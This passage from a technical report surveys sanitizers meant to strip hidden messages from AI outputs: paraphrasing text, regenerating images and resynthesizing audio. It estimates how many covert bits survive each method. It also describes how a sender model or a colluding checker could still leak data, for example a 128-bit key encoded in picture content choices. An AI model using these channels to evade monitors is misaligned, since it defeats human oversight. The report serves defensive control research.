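Sometimes the weaker model understands a text but can't produce a good alternative. If the sender illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, the paraphraser may suspect that the choice carries a message but have no other example that works. Roger and Greenblatt's extreme case is a large prime number for use in cryptography, which a model may not be able to replace. They use program code to illustrate a second problem, in which the paraphraser doesn't understand the text well enough to tell what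 it can safely change. They suggest penalizing the sender for choices that are hard to paraphrase, for example by rewarding it for using the standard textbook example. This moves some of the work to the stronger model but also discourages original answers that might be better.

Names and codes pose a problem even for a paraphraser that usually notices them. Suppose that the receiver and the paraphraser each notice an n-bit code in a fraction q of answers, independently of each other. The message gets through when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so Roger and Greenblatt estimate the capacity as

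n · q · (1 − q).

For a 30-bit code and q = 90%, this is 2.7 bits per answer. A wider gap between the models raises the number. If the receiver notices 99% of codes and the paraphraser only 70%, it is 30 × 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 8.9 bits.

Training can make up for some of the weakness. Anwar and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to paraphrase reasoning about coin flips, in which a sender used code words such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. They rewarded the paraphraser when a model that didn't know the code could use the text nearly as well as the sender could, and penalized it for changing the sender's final answer. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the difference between how well the two models could use the text, while an otherwise similar paraphraser without that reward did not.

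The trained paraphraser made the hidden reasoning readable instead of deleting it, which is more useful to a supervisor. But the sender had only four code words, and the training reward came from a task in which understanding them mattered. A developer who doesn't know what the hidden message is for would find it harder to set up such a reward.

A stronger model could also check the weaker one's paraphrase for missing or altered facts. But if the checker might cooperate with the sender, its decisions can also carry hidden messages. Suppose it can reject up to seven paraphrases, and the sanitizer delivers the first one it accepts, or the eighth if it rejects the first seven. The checker then chooses which of eight versions the user receives, and that choice may carry up to 3 bits. Letting it judge only one paraphrase, and sending rejected answers to a person, would reduce the maximum to 1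 bit.

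## Sanitizing images

An image file can hide data outside the picture itself. A sanitizer that decodes the file and writes only the pixel values to a new one removes metadata, embedded thumbnails and anything added after the picture data, and most viewers lose nothing they need. Data hidden in the pixels is harder to remove because every operation on them also does some damage to the image. The builder has to measure both that damage and how much hidden data the operation removes.

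### What each operation does to the pixels

The brightness value 142 is 10001110 in binary. If a sanitizer replaces the last two bits with random ones, the value becomes a random number from 140 to 143, and any payload in those bits is destroyed. Whitehead, in *Towards Eliminating Steganographic Communication*, extended this idea to the other places where hiding programs of the time stored data. The sanitizer collected the bits from all of them, encrypted them with a random key and wrote the result back. Flipping the bits would not work, because the receiver could flip them back. Whitehead tested 26 publicly available hiding programs at three sanitizing strengths. The weakest removed most messages, but most watermarks survived it. The second removed every message without visible damage.

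Gaussian noise adds a random number, usually small, to every pixel value. This destroys payloads hidden in the low-order bits, but a receiver can average out the noise if the sender spread each hidden bit over many pixels.

JPEG separates brightness from color, usually halves the resolution of the color in each direction, and then works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels:

1. A discrete cosine transform describes the 64 values in a block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine. Each pattern gets a weight.
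2. The encoder divides each weight by a fixed step, which is larger for finer patterns and lower quality settings.
3. It rounds the result to a whole number and stores that.
4. The decoder multiplies the number by the step and turns the weights back into pixels.

The rounding causes most of the damage to a hidden message. Suppose a weight is 37 and the step is 10. The encoder stores 4, and the decoder gets 40. If the sender had raised the weight to 38, the change would be lost because the decoder would still get 40, but a change to 46 would survive because the decoder would get 50.

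A sender can change the weights more without changing the pixels more. Raising or lowering each of the 64 pixels by one level in a random-looking pattern changes each weight by about 1. If the same one-level changes follow a single wave pattern, they change only one weight, by √64 = 8. With a step of 10, a change of 1 alters the stored number about 10% of the time, and a change of 8 alters it about 80% of the time. JPEG therefore removes fine, noise-like payloads much better than smooth ones.

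Resizing replaces neighboring pixels with weighted averages, which removes the finest detail. Cropping keeps the remaining pixels intact but shifts their positions, so a receiver that reads each bit from a fixed position reads the wrong pixels. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) tested marks that assign each bit to a square block of pixels. Halving the brightness and cropping away half the picture each caused the same average pixel change (a PSNR of about 12.2 dB), but the receiver misread only 0.01% of the bits after the brightness change, compared with 49% after the crop. Across 31 operations, the size of the pixel change had almost no relation to the number of errors.

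Resynthesis replaces the pixels altogether. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that reduces a picture to a short list of numbers and one that rebuilds a picture from the list. Faint patterns tend to disappear because the list has no room for them. A diffusion model first adds noise to the picture:

noisy picture = √a · original + √(1 − a) · noise.

The picture is almost unchanged when a is close to 1 and almost all noise when a is close to 0. A network trained on ordinary pictures then removes the noise. Where the noise has covered the original detail, the network fills in plausible new detail, and nothing in its training leads it to restore a hidden pattern.

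| Operation | Usually removes | Often leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Randomizing low-order bits | Payloads in those bits | Patterns stronger than the bits replaced |
| Gaussian noise | Low-order payloads | Marks spread over many pixels |
| JPEG | Low-order payloads, faint fine patterns | Smooth patterns, marks trained against JPEG |
| Resizing | Payloads in the finest detail | Marks trained against resizing |
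| Cropping | Marks that depend on exact positions | Marks that the receiver can realign |
| Autoencoder | Most faint detail | Part of a robust mark |
| Diffusion | Detail weaker than the added noise | Layout, objects and meaning |

### Why marks trained against JPEG survive it

Most recent image watermarks use one network to embed the message and another to decode it. During training, the developer damages the watermarked images and adjusts both networks so that the decoder reads more bits correctly. Adjusting the embedder requires calculating how a small change in the pixels would affect the decoder's output after compression. Rounding during compression interferes with this calculation, because a small change usually leaves the rounded number the same, so its calculated effect is zero.

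MBRS, a system that Bistroń and Piotrowski describe, switches at random during training between real JPEG, a smooth imitation of JPEG and no compression. The imitation lets the training program adjust the embedder, which the rounding in real JPEG prevents, and real JPEG gives the decoder realistic examples. The embedder can then learn to put the message into patterns that rounding preserves.

Training the decoder alone did not make hidden messages more robust to JPEG compression in a test by Bistroń and Piotrowski. They took an embedder trained without compression, kept it fixed, and retrained its decoder on real JPEG files. At JPEG quality 75, the retrained decoder had an error rate of 39.5%, compared with 28.8% for the original. They conclude that a decoder can't recover information that compression has already removed. But the retrained decoder also missed information that survived compression,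 since the original decoder did better on the same images.

Retraining the decoder worked very well against blur. The original decoder misread 48.9% of a 64-bit payload after a strong blur, which suggests that almost nothing survived. A decoder trained on color changes and a milder blur misread only 7.5% of the bits in the same pictures. If errors are independent, the estimated amount of information that survived rises from 0.02 bits to about 39. The sender had changed nothing, so a tester who used only the original decoder would have wrongly concluded that the blur had closed the channel.

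### Larger payloads

Bistroń and Piotrowski also measured how robustness changes with payload size. They hid 64 to 16,384 bits in 256 × 256 pixel images, using networks that weren't trained to withstand damage. The table gives the bit error rate for each payload, followed in parentheses by the number of usable bits, calculated as payload × (1 − h(error rate)). The noise was typically about 8 brightness levels, and the crop kept 80% of the area.

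| Payload | PSNR of marked picture | No sanitizer | JPEG 90 | JPEG 75 | Noise | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 39.1 dB | 0.01% (64) | 11% (32) | 29% (9) | 19% (19) | 18% (20) |
| 256 bits | 39.5 dB | 0.01% (256) | 19% (75) | 40% (7) | 30% (31) | 37% (12) |
| 1,024 bits | 38.4 dB | 0.01% (1,022) | 37% (53) | 48% (1) | 34% (78) | 46% (5) |
| 16,384 bits | 36.1 dB | 0.06% (16,300) | 45% (106) | 49% (2) | 41% (355) | 50% (0) |

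Larger payloads have higher error rates but can still deliver more usable bits. Under noise, the error rate doubles from the smallest payload to the largest, while the number of usable bits rises from 19 to 355. Part of this increase comes from a stronger mark, since the largest payload's PSNR is 3 dB lower, which means about twice the squared change to the image.

Less of the message survives cropping as the payload grows, because each bit has a smaller block. At 64 bits, the blocks are 32 pixels wide, so a small shift leaves most of each block where the receiver expects it. At 16,384 bits, they are only 2 pixels wide. To separate the effect of block size from that of payload, Bistroń and Piotrowski put four bits in each 8-pixel block instead of one. Errors after a rotation of 10 degrees rose only from 49.1% to 49.8%, but both rates were too close to 50% for the comparison to be very informative.

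The remedy for shifted blocks is to realign the picture before reading it. A receiver that can do this would recover much of what cropping or rotation seems to remove. A sanitizer's builder therefore shouldn't rely on a fixed crop, because a receiver could learn its position, and should test even random crops against a receiver that tries to realign the picture.

### SUDS and DM-SUDS

A blind sanitizer is one whose builder uses no examples of the hiding methods it has to stop. Robinette, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SUDS*, trained an autoencoder only on clean pictures. They tested it on three ways of hiding one picture inside another:

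- Least significant bit (LSB) hiding stores the secret picture in low-order bits.
- Dependent deep hiding (DDH) uses a neural network that adapts the secret to each cover.
- Universal deep hiding (UDH) uses a network to turn the secret into a pattern that can go on any cover.

On small pictures of handwritten digits, SUDS made the secrets unrecognizable, while Gaussian noise with a typical size of 5 levels left them readable. SUDS also removed the secrets from color pictures, but it blurred the cover images.

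In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) replaced the autoencoder with a publicly available diffusion model and called the system DM-SUDS. They judged it by normalized correlation, which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. They counted a sanitization as successful if the correlation was at least 0.95 between the sanitized picture and the original cover, and at most 0.30 between the recovered secret and the true one. The table gives both correlations, cover first, averaged over 1,000 pairs of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. "Frequency noise" is noise added to the wave weights instead of the pixels.

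| Sanitizer | LSB | DDH | UDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.39 |
| Frequency noise | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.82 |
| SUDS | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.94 / 0.04 |
| DM-SUDS | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.04 |

Only DM-SUDS met both thresholds for all three methods. The Gaussian noise in this test, typically about 20 levels in size, destroyed the low-order payload but not the payloads hidden by neural networks. It also damaged the covers more than DM-SUDS did.

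The added noise was essential. When Robinette and colleagues gave the picture to the denoising network without adding noise first, the secret was still discernible at high settings. The secret also remained when they added too little noise, while too much blurred the cover. Fewer than half of the 40 noise settings met the thresholds for both removing the secret and preserving the cover.

They also tested 500 larger pictures (128 by 128 pixels) from the ImageNet collection. DM-SUDS reduced the correlation for DDH secrets to 0.04. For PRIS, a hiding method designed to survive JPEG compression, it lowered the correlation only to 0.30, the threshold for success.

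A correlation of 0.30 can leave a lot of information about the secret picture. If the pixel values were independent and followed a bell curve, each would carry ½ · log₂(1/(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.068 bits, or about 3,300 bits over the whole picture. The true figure is probably much lower, because neighboring pixels are not independent and two unrelated photographs may look slightly alike. But the threshold measures whether the secret picture is recognizable, and a sender doesn't need a recognizable picture to leak a 128-bit key.

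### A sanitizer aimed at the receiver's decoder

Diffusion models can also create pictures with a message hidden inside. Pulsar does this by hiding bits in the random choices a model makes while generating a picture, and it adds an error-correcting code. In *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*, Frants and Agaian (2025) try to stop Pulsar with much smaller changes than ordinary regeneration makes. Their sanitizer, ADS, adds a little noise, makes the small change that it calculates would most disrupt a standard denoising network, and then denoises the picture once. ADS uses this network in place of the receiver's decoder, which the sanitizer's builder doesn't know.

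In one study, researchers hid 8,192 bytes in each of 64 images measuring 256 by 256 pixels. They counted a decoding as failed if more than 48% of the bits were wrong.

| Treatment | Failed decodings | Bit error rate | PSNR | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 28.8% | No change | Under 1 ms |
| Light noise and denoising only | 8% | 47.0% | 50.5 dB | 28 ms |
| Resizing to 224 pixels and back | 59% | 48.2% | 36.3 dB | 2.0 ms |
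| JPEG 90 | 89% | 48.5% | 43.4 dB | 1.8 ms |
| ADS, color-aware version | 98% | 48.6% | 46.3 dB | 83 ms |
| JPEG 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 37.5 dB | 1.7 ms |
| ADS, basic version | 100% | 49.5% | 43.8 dB | 83 ms |

The failure rates exaggerate the differences, because many of the error rates are close to the 48% cutoff. If the payload bits were random and the errors independent, JPEG 90 would leave about 41 bits per picture and the color-aware ADS about 39, although their failure rates are 89% and 98%. JPEG 70 would leave about 10 bits, and basic ADS about 6. The main advantage of ADS is therefore that it damages the picture less. JPEG 70 is about 50 times faster and also stopped every message.

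The test covers only one hiding method, and the sender didn't adapt to the sanitizer. ADS works because Pulsar's decoder has to rerun the diffusion process accurately, so a decoder that works differently might be unaffected. Even for Pulsar, 64 failures out of 64 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

### Regeneration against robust watermarks

Marks built to survive damage are a harder test of regeneration. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, compared four such marks in pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each mark had a PSNR of 48 dB, which means it typically changed each color value by one level. Their own system, SNW, uses the same basic network as an earlier one called PixelSeal, but they trained it differently and added a secret key. The table gives the number of usable bits per picture,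 which they calculated from the share of bits read correctly.

| Treatment | SNW | PixelSeal | VideoSeal | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 241 | 226 | 63 |
| Resizing by half | 684 | 240 | 224 | 61 |
| JPEG 50 | 643 | 224 | 209 | 49 |
| Crop to 50% | 102 | 144 | 5 | Under 1 |
| Autoencoder | 380 | 142 | 148 | 45 |
| Diffusion, 2 steps | 368 | 133 | 143 | 42 |
| Diffusion, 4 steps | 298 | 91 | 100 | 18 |
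| Diffusion, 8 steps | 112 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| Diffusion, 20 steps | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

JPEG at quality 50 removes only 6% of the SNW payload, and resizing removes almost nothing. An autoencoder removes a little under half, which still leaves room for nearly three 128-bit keys in one picture. After eight diffusion steps, two pictures together could still carry one key. A builder who tested only TrustMark would have thought eight steps were nearly enough.

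After 20 steps, all four marks are down to between 0.7 and 0.9 bits. A completely closed channel would give about the same result if Gesny and Giboulot calculated capacity separately for each picture, because the small-sample error described earlier would then add 0.72 bits on average, however long the mark. Heavy regeneration therefore seems to stop these four decoders. The table of surviving bits doesn't measure how much it changed the pictures.

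Larger payloads are also possible. Petrov and colleagues' Chunky Seal already has a nominal payload of 1,024 bits, and SNW nearly tripled PixelSeal's capacity without a larger network, so a sanitizer that barely stopped watermarks from 2025 may fail against those from 2026.

A sanitizer can remove a mark with less damage if its builder knows the decoder. Gesny and Giboulot estimate that a tiny change to a picture can produce a change about 1,079 times as large in the PixelSeal decoder's internal output, while the ratio for an older, hand-designed watermark is 1. They cite UnMarker, a removal attack from 2025, as one of several studies showing that marks from modern watermarking networks are easy to erase, copy or forge. But a covert sender can keep its decoder private, so the sanitizer's builder can't rely on knowing it.

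### Is removal provable?

Frants and Agaian summarize a 2024 conference paper, *Invisible image watermarks are provably removable using generative AI*, as showing that removal works under suitable conditions. Those conditions probably concern how much of the hidden message survives the noise step. The final picture can depend on the original only through the noisy version, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more of the message than the noisy version does.

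Suppose the sender changes each color value by about one level and the sanitizer adds noise with a typical size of σ levels directly to the pixels. By Costa's formula, even a receiver who has the original picture can then get at most

½ · log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits per value.

A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image has about 3.1 million color values. The limit on hidden data is about 3,600 bits with noise of 25 levels and about 230 bits with noise of 100 levels. These limits hold for any possible decoder, and later denoising cannot raise them.

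However, the limits are well above zero. To make a marked picture nearly indistinguishable from its original, the noise must be large compared with the mark's total size. For this mark, that size is √3,145,728 ≈ 1,770 levels, far more than the 255 levels a pixel can have. Adding enough pixel noise to guarantee complete removal from a large picture would therefore leave nothing to see.

Many diffusion models instead add the noise to the short list of numbers that an autoencoder makes from the image. This strengthens the guarantee if the autoencoder has already shrunk the mark, but a sender who knows the autoencoder may be able to design a mark that it preserves. Proofs of removal also assume that the hidden message changes an existing picture only slightly, but a sender who controls the generator isn't bound by that limit.

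### Messages in layout and meaning

A diffusion model begins with random numbers, called the seed, that affect the layout and fine detail of the picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes marks added to a finished picture from marks added while the model generates it. Gaussian-Shading, a method of the second kind, uses an encrypted message to decide which seed numbers are positive and which are negative. The receiver runs the model backward to estimate the seed, then reads the encrypted message from the signs. There is no unmarked original to compare the picture with, so PSNR doesn't apply.

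*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) measures how accurately a receiver can recover the seed. For 512 by 512 pixel pictures from the model Sana, the average squared error was 0.21 without a sanitizer and 0.42 after JPEG 50. At 0.42, about one in five of the seed's numbers would be recovered with the wrong sign. The seed has 8,192 numbers, so a sender who used the signs of all of them could still deliver about 2,000 bits. That is roughly three times what SNW delivers after the same compression, in a picture a quarter of the size.

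Cropping half the picture raised the error to 1.94, close to the average difference of 2 between unrelated seeds, so the receiver could read almost nothing. Gesny and Giboulot confirm that no current mark of this type withstands such a crop. According to Bistroń and Piotrowski, the marks that best resist rotation and cropping are seed patterns that carry no message. Their shape looks the same from different angles, which leaves little room for data.

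Regeneration should remove the bits of a seed message that depend on fine detail, because it replaces that detail. Bits that depend on the layout may survive, since the layout stays recognizable, but more regeneration steps should remove more of them. Gesny and Giboulot used a setting at which Sana generates an entire picture in 25 steps. If the same setting applied to their removal test, the 20-step treatment that stopped all four robust marks redid most of the picture.

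Messages can also be hidden in what an image shows, rather than in the seed or a pixel pattern. If a user asks for a picture of a kitchen, the model can make the cup one of eight colors, put the window on the left or the right, and choose among four times of day. If all these choices are equally suitable, they carry 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits, and 22 such pictures can leak a 128-bit key. A viewer sees all these features but has no reason to think they mean anything. Regenerating the image doesn't remove the message if the cup's color, the window's position and the time of day stay the same.

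Light regeneration leaves hundreds of bits of a robust mark, so the claim that regeneration removes every imperceptible mark is false in that case. Heavy regeneration stops the pixel marks tested so far, but it can't stop a message in the image's content unless it changes that content.

A sanitizer could remove such a message by describing the picture in a few fixed fields, as it would a text, and having another model draw a new picture from them. For the kitchen, the only field might be "kitchen", and the sanitizer's own model would choose the cup, the window and the light. This suits decorative illustrations but would be useless for a medical scan, a product photograph or a picture of a particular person.

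### Faces, small print and charts

A good average score can hide serious local damage. Suppose a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has a caption 200 pixels wide and 15 high, which takes up 0.3% of the picture. If a sanitizer made the caption unreadable, with a typical error of 100 levels, and left everything else alone, the PSNR would still be 33.6 dB. DM-SUDS averaged about 28 to 29 dB on ImageNet, so a score in that range doesn't show whether small print is still readable.

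Resynthesis is particularly risky for small detail. Sana's autoencoder represents a 512 by 512 picture with 8,192 numbers, one for every 96 color values. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which could contain ten letters of small print or one face in a group photograph, gets an average of 32 numbers. The decoder has to fill in the rest from patterns it learned in training, so it may produce a sharp but wrong digit, or a convincing face that looks like someone else. These errors are harder to notice than JPEG damage, which looks like blur, blocks or halos around letters.

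A tester can find this kind of damage by running text recognition software on each picture before and after sanitizing and comparing every character. For charts, the tester can compare the values read from the bars or lines. For faces, the tester can check whether a face recognition program still matches them to the same person.

If the sanitizer skipped small print, messages could be hidden there. The caption in the example has 9,000 color values, and their lowest-order bits alone could carry 9,000 hidden bits. Treating text and charts as structured content is safer. If a caption should be pure black on white, the sanitizer can change every pixel to whichever of those two colors is closer, which erases faint marks and sharpens the letters. It can also read the caption and redraw it in a standard font.

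A chart can be canonicalized even more thoroughly. The sanitizer can extract the numbers, round them to the precision the reader needs, and draw a new chart with standard colors, fonts and spacing. Only the numbers and labels can then carry a message, and the sanitizer can treat them like any other text. A photograph of a face has no such standard form. If the exact likeness matters, the sanitizer can only apply light compression or noise, and a robust mark of several hundred bits may survive.

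## Sanitizing audio

A sanitizer can reduce recorded speech to something close to a standard form, which it can't do with photographs or music. Many listeners need only the words, so the sanitizer can transcribe the recording, discard the audio and have a synthetic voice read the transcript. The table lists the available operations from mildest to most severe, with what each one keeps.

| Operation | Words | Voice | Timing | Music |
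|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inaudible frequencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise too quiet to hear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small change of speed | Yes | Nearly | Slightly altered | Pitch shifts unless corrected |
| MP3 at a moderate bitrate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loses some fine detail |
| Neural codec | Usually | Close | Yes | Depends on the codec |
| Vocoder | Usually | Close | Yes | Poor if trained on speech |
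| Voice conversion to the same speaker | Usually | Close | Yes | No |
| Transcribing and speaking again | Apart from recognition errors | Only by imitation | No | No |

### Filters, noise and changes of speed

People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz (cycles per second), but a recording with 48,000 samples a second can hold frequencies up to 24,000. Filtering out the inaudible frequencies erases any message hidden there, but does not affect a message hidden among the frequencies the listener needs. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) removed everything above 2,000 hertz, which muffles speech. This made WavMark, a watermark from 2023, undetectable, but AudioSeal, from 2024, was as easy to detect as before.

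Very quiet noise works against payloads hidden in the lowest-order bit of each sound sample. *A Training-Free Proactive Defense Against Partial Speech Manipulation via Self-Embedding Steganography* (2026) describes a scheme that hides 980 bits this way in each second of speech, enough for a compressed copy of the speech itself. A recording with 16,000 samples a second has room for 15 copies of those bits, and the receiver recovered them perfectly even after someone had replaced part of the recording. A sanitizer that randomized the lowest bit of every sample would still destroy the payload, because it would randomize all 15 copies.

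Robust marks survive noise that is plainly audible. Liu, Li and Yin (2026), in *VocBulwark*, hid 100 bits in each second of synthetic speech and added noise with about a third of the speech's power. The best version of their system still read 99.9% of the bits correctly.

Changing a recording's speed moves every sample, so a receiver that looks for bits at fixed times looks in the wrong places. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) tested eleven ordinary audio operations and found that changing the speed damaged watermarks most. At speeds between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original, four earlier watermarks had bit accuracies of 49% to 55%, against 82% for the better version of the paper's own system. But a receiver can try many speeds and keep the one that gives a readable message. Varying the speed slightly during the recording should be harder to undo. Playing a recording 1% faster also raises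 its pitch by about a sixth of a semitone, which musicians would object to sooner than other listeners.

### MP3-type compression

MP3 divides sound into frequency bands and rounds their strengths, most coarsely where louder sounds mask the error. Like JPEG, it removes faint detail but leaves marks designed to survive it. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) tested AudioSeal on three-second clips compressed to MP3 at 32 kilobits per second (kbps), and the receiver read all 16 bits of the message in every clip.

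However, the result depends on the setup. Liu and colleagues tested one-second clips at 64 kbps, a milder setting, and found that only 55% of AudioSeal's bits were correct. A builder who relied on that figure would think MP3 compression blocks nearly all hidden information.

A sender who controls the generator can send much more hidden data than either watermark carries. If errors are independent, Yan and colleagues' diffusion scheme still delivers about 5,600 usable bits per second after 64-kbps MP3 compression, which is nearly 9% of the MP3's bitrate.

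### How a neural codec rebuilds sound

A neural codec compresses audio with trained networks and works in three stages:

1. An encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of frames. EnCodec, the codec that most of these tests use, turns each second of sound into 75 frames of 128 numbers.
2. Residual vector quantization replaces each frame with entries from fixed lists called codebooks. The codec picks the closest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it from the frame, and looks up the remainder in the second. It continues in this way until it has used all its codebooks.
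3. A decoder adds up the chosen entries and generates a new waveform from them.

Choosing one of the 1,024 entries in a codebook takes 10 bits. With eight codebooks and 75 frames per second, the codec keeps 8 × 75 × 10 = 6,000 bits per second. The original audio uses 384,000 bits per second, at 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample.

Quantization removes a faint mark when the marked frame and the clean frame have the same closest codebook entries. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* when they tried to force a watermark through the codebooks. Bit accuracy stayed below about 70%, and they abandoned that design.

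The bitrate also caps how much hidden data can get through. By the data-processing inequality, a sanitizer that rebuilds the sound only from 6,000 bits per second can't pass on more than 6,000 hidden bits per second. The SNAC codec, at 0.98 kbps, lowers the limit to 980 bits per second, which still leaves plenty of room for a 128-bit key.

### The codec tests of 2026

Chernin and Fetaya compared their watermark, CRAW, with five earlier ones on 2,620 speech clips, using messages of 10 to 20 bits. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked clips found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. They allowed false alarms on 1% of clean clips, so a detector that can no longer detect the mark scores about 0.02.

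| Codec | Five earlier watermarks | CRAW |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 0 to 0.252 | 0.987 |
| FACodec | 0 to 0.149 | 0.974 |
| TiCodec | 0 to 0.075 | 0.826 |

An F1 score of 0.252 means detecting about 15% of the marked clips, 0.987 about 98%, and 0.826 about 71%. These detection rates also indicate how much of CRAW's ten-bit message survived. Ten random bits match a given message in at least nine places about 1% of the time, so under the false-alarm limit a clip probably needed nine correct bits to count as marked. If so, at least 5 usable bits per clip survived EnCodec.

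Most of CRAW's gain in robustness over Timbre, the earlier watermark it builds on, came from training. On 200 of the clips, training Timbre against FACodec and other kinds of damage raised its score after EnCodec from 0.077 to 0.994, even though the training did not include EnCodec. A sender may therefore not need to know which codec the sanitizer uses. The training initially made the mark more audible, lowering PESQ, a standard speech-quality score, from 4.0 to 3.1, but further changes brought it back to 4.0.

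This kind of transfer isn't reliable. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained seven versions of a zero-bit mark that differed only in the codecs used during training. The table gives the percentage of marked recordings detected for three of these versions and for AudioSeal, at a false alarm rate of 1% on clean recordings.

| Sanitizer | No codec in training | Trained on EnCodec | Trained on Mimi and SNAC | AudioSeal |
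|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 1.4 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 62.7 |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 1.4 | 6.8 | 98.0 | 100 |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 1.2 | 2.2 | 62.6 | 2.2 |
| NanoCodec, 1.89 kbps | 1.8 | 1.9 | 77.2 | 0.9 |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 0.9 | 1.1 | 83.6 | 1.3 |
| SNAC, 0.98 kbps | 0.5 | 0.9 | 80.0 | 1.0 |
| Two random codecs in a row | 1.0 | 14.4 | 50.9 | 7.2 |
| Three random codecs in a row | 1.5 | 5.0 | 21.9 | 1.8 |

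Training on EnCodec protected the mark against EnCodec and almost nothing else. Training on two codecs with very low bitrates protected it much more widely, probably because it forced the mark into parts of the sound that every codec has to keep. A sanitizer can counter this by running each recording through two or three randomly chosen codecs, though each pass degrades the speech. Even a zero-bit mark can carry a message if the sender marks some recordings and not others. At the detection rates in the table, this method would convey about 0.29 bits per recording after two random codecs and 0.09 after three.

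For longer messages, detection overstates how much of the message gets through. Brulec and colleagues tested their DeltaMark scheme on 2,000 three-second clips. It hid 16 bits in each clip by altering the numbers EnCodec's encoder produced before the decoder turned them back into sound.

| Sanitizer | Mark detected | All 16 bits correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.4% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps, once | 99.9% | 84.0% |
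| EnCodec, 24 kbps, four times | 89.3% | 24.6% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 92.5% | 37.0% |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 54.6% | 4.1% |
| DAC, three settings | 96.5% to 99.5% | 56.5% to 76.1% |
| TiCodec | 6.9% | 0% |

About 5 bits per clip survive the EnCodec codec at 6 kbps and 0.4 bits at 3 kbps, calculated with Roger and Greenblatt's formula for whole messages. The DeltaMark watermark survived DAC, a codec it was not trained on, but failed under another codec, TiCodec. The CRAW watermark mostly survived TiCodec.

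NeuMark, by Wu and colleagues, spreads a 16-bit message across all eight codebook layers of SpeechTokenizer. Its better version kept 98% of the bits correct after EnCodec at 6 kbps and 92% at 3 kbps, but only 54% after WavTokenizer, a codec with a single codebook. WavTokenizer also reduced all five rival schemes to between 50% and 55%.

In the same comparison, AudioSeal's bit accuracy after DAC at 16,000 samples a second was 31%, which is easy to misread because reversing every bit raises it to 69%. That leaves 1.7 usable bits per clip if the test messages were random, about three times as many as after EnCodec at 6 kbps, where accuracy was 61%.

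Hu and colleagues found that the same codec can give opposite results at different sampling rates. They hid 32 bits in clips of up to 2.5 seconds. More training on EnCodec at 24,000 samples a second raised bit accuracy after that codec from 78.8% to 97.1%, or from about 8 usable bits to 26, but reduced sound quality somewhat. When they resampled the audio to 16,000 samples a second before applying EnCodec, accuracy stayed close to chance in every version.

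VocBulwark, which adds its message while a model generates the waveform, has the highest surviving payload. In the version built on the speech generator DiffWave, 99.5% of the bits were correct after EnCodec at 6 kbps and 91.7% after TiCodec. That leaves about 96 and 59 usable bits per second, respectively, so just over two seconds of audio could carry a 128-bit key through TiCodec. On speech not used in training, TiCodec left about 41 bits per second. The results for the version built on HiFi-GAN are less trustworthy, because its six figures for MP3 and Opus compression are identical to its figures for noise and filtering.

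*MARC* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) put 12-bit messages into generated speech and music. Across nine codec conditions, its decoder read 95% to 99% of the bits correctly in speech and 77% to 88% in music. These figures probably overstate what a covert receiver could read, because a covert receiver doesn't know the message in advance. MARC's decoder uses the claimed message to align the audio and is also given a check value calculated from the true message. With a wrong check value, accuracy on untouched speech fell from 98% to 78%.

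The next table converts these results into usable bits. The estimates assume independent errors, except those for CRAW and DeltaMark, which come from the detection threshold and the whole-message formula.

| Scheme | Bits hidden | Usable after EnCodec | After the most damaging codec tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAW | 10 per clip | At least 5 | 71% of clips detected (TiCodec) |
| DeltaMark | 16 per 3 seconds | 5 | No whole message (TiCodec) |
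| NeuMark | 16 per clip | 14 | 0.1 (WavTokenizer) |
| Hu and colleagues' scheme | 32 per 2.5 seconds | 26 | Almost none (EnCodec after resampling) |
| MARC, speech | 12 per clip | 11 | 9 (VoiceCraft) |
| MARC, music | 12 per clip | 5 | 3 (SoCodec, SemantiCodec) |
| VocBulwark | 100 per second | 96 per second | 59 per second (TiCodec) |

Resynthesis by a codec removes most marks that weren't designed to survive it, but a prepared sender can make marks that survive many codecs. No single codec here does the most damage to every scheme. A builder who wants to use one should test several, vary their settings, including the sampling rate, and assume that the sender has trained against all of them.

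### Vocoders and voice conversion

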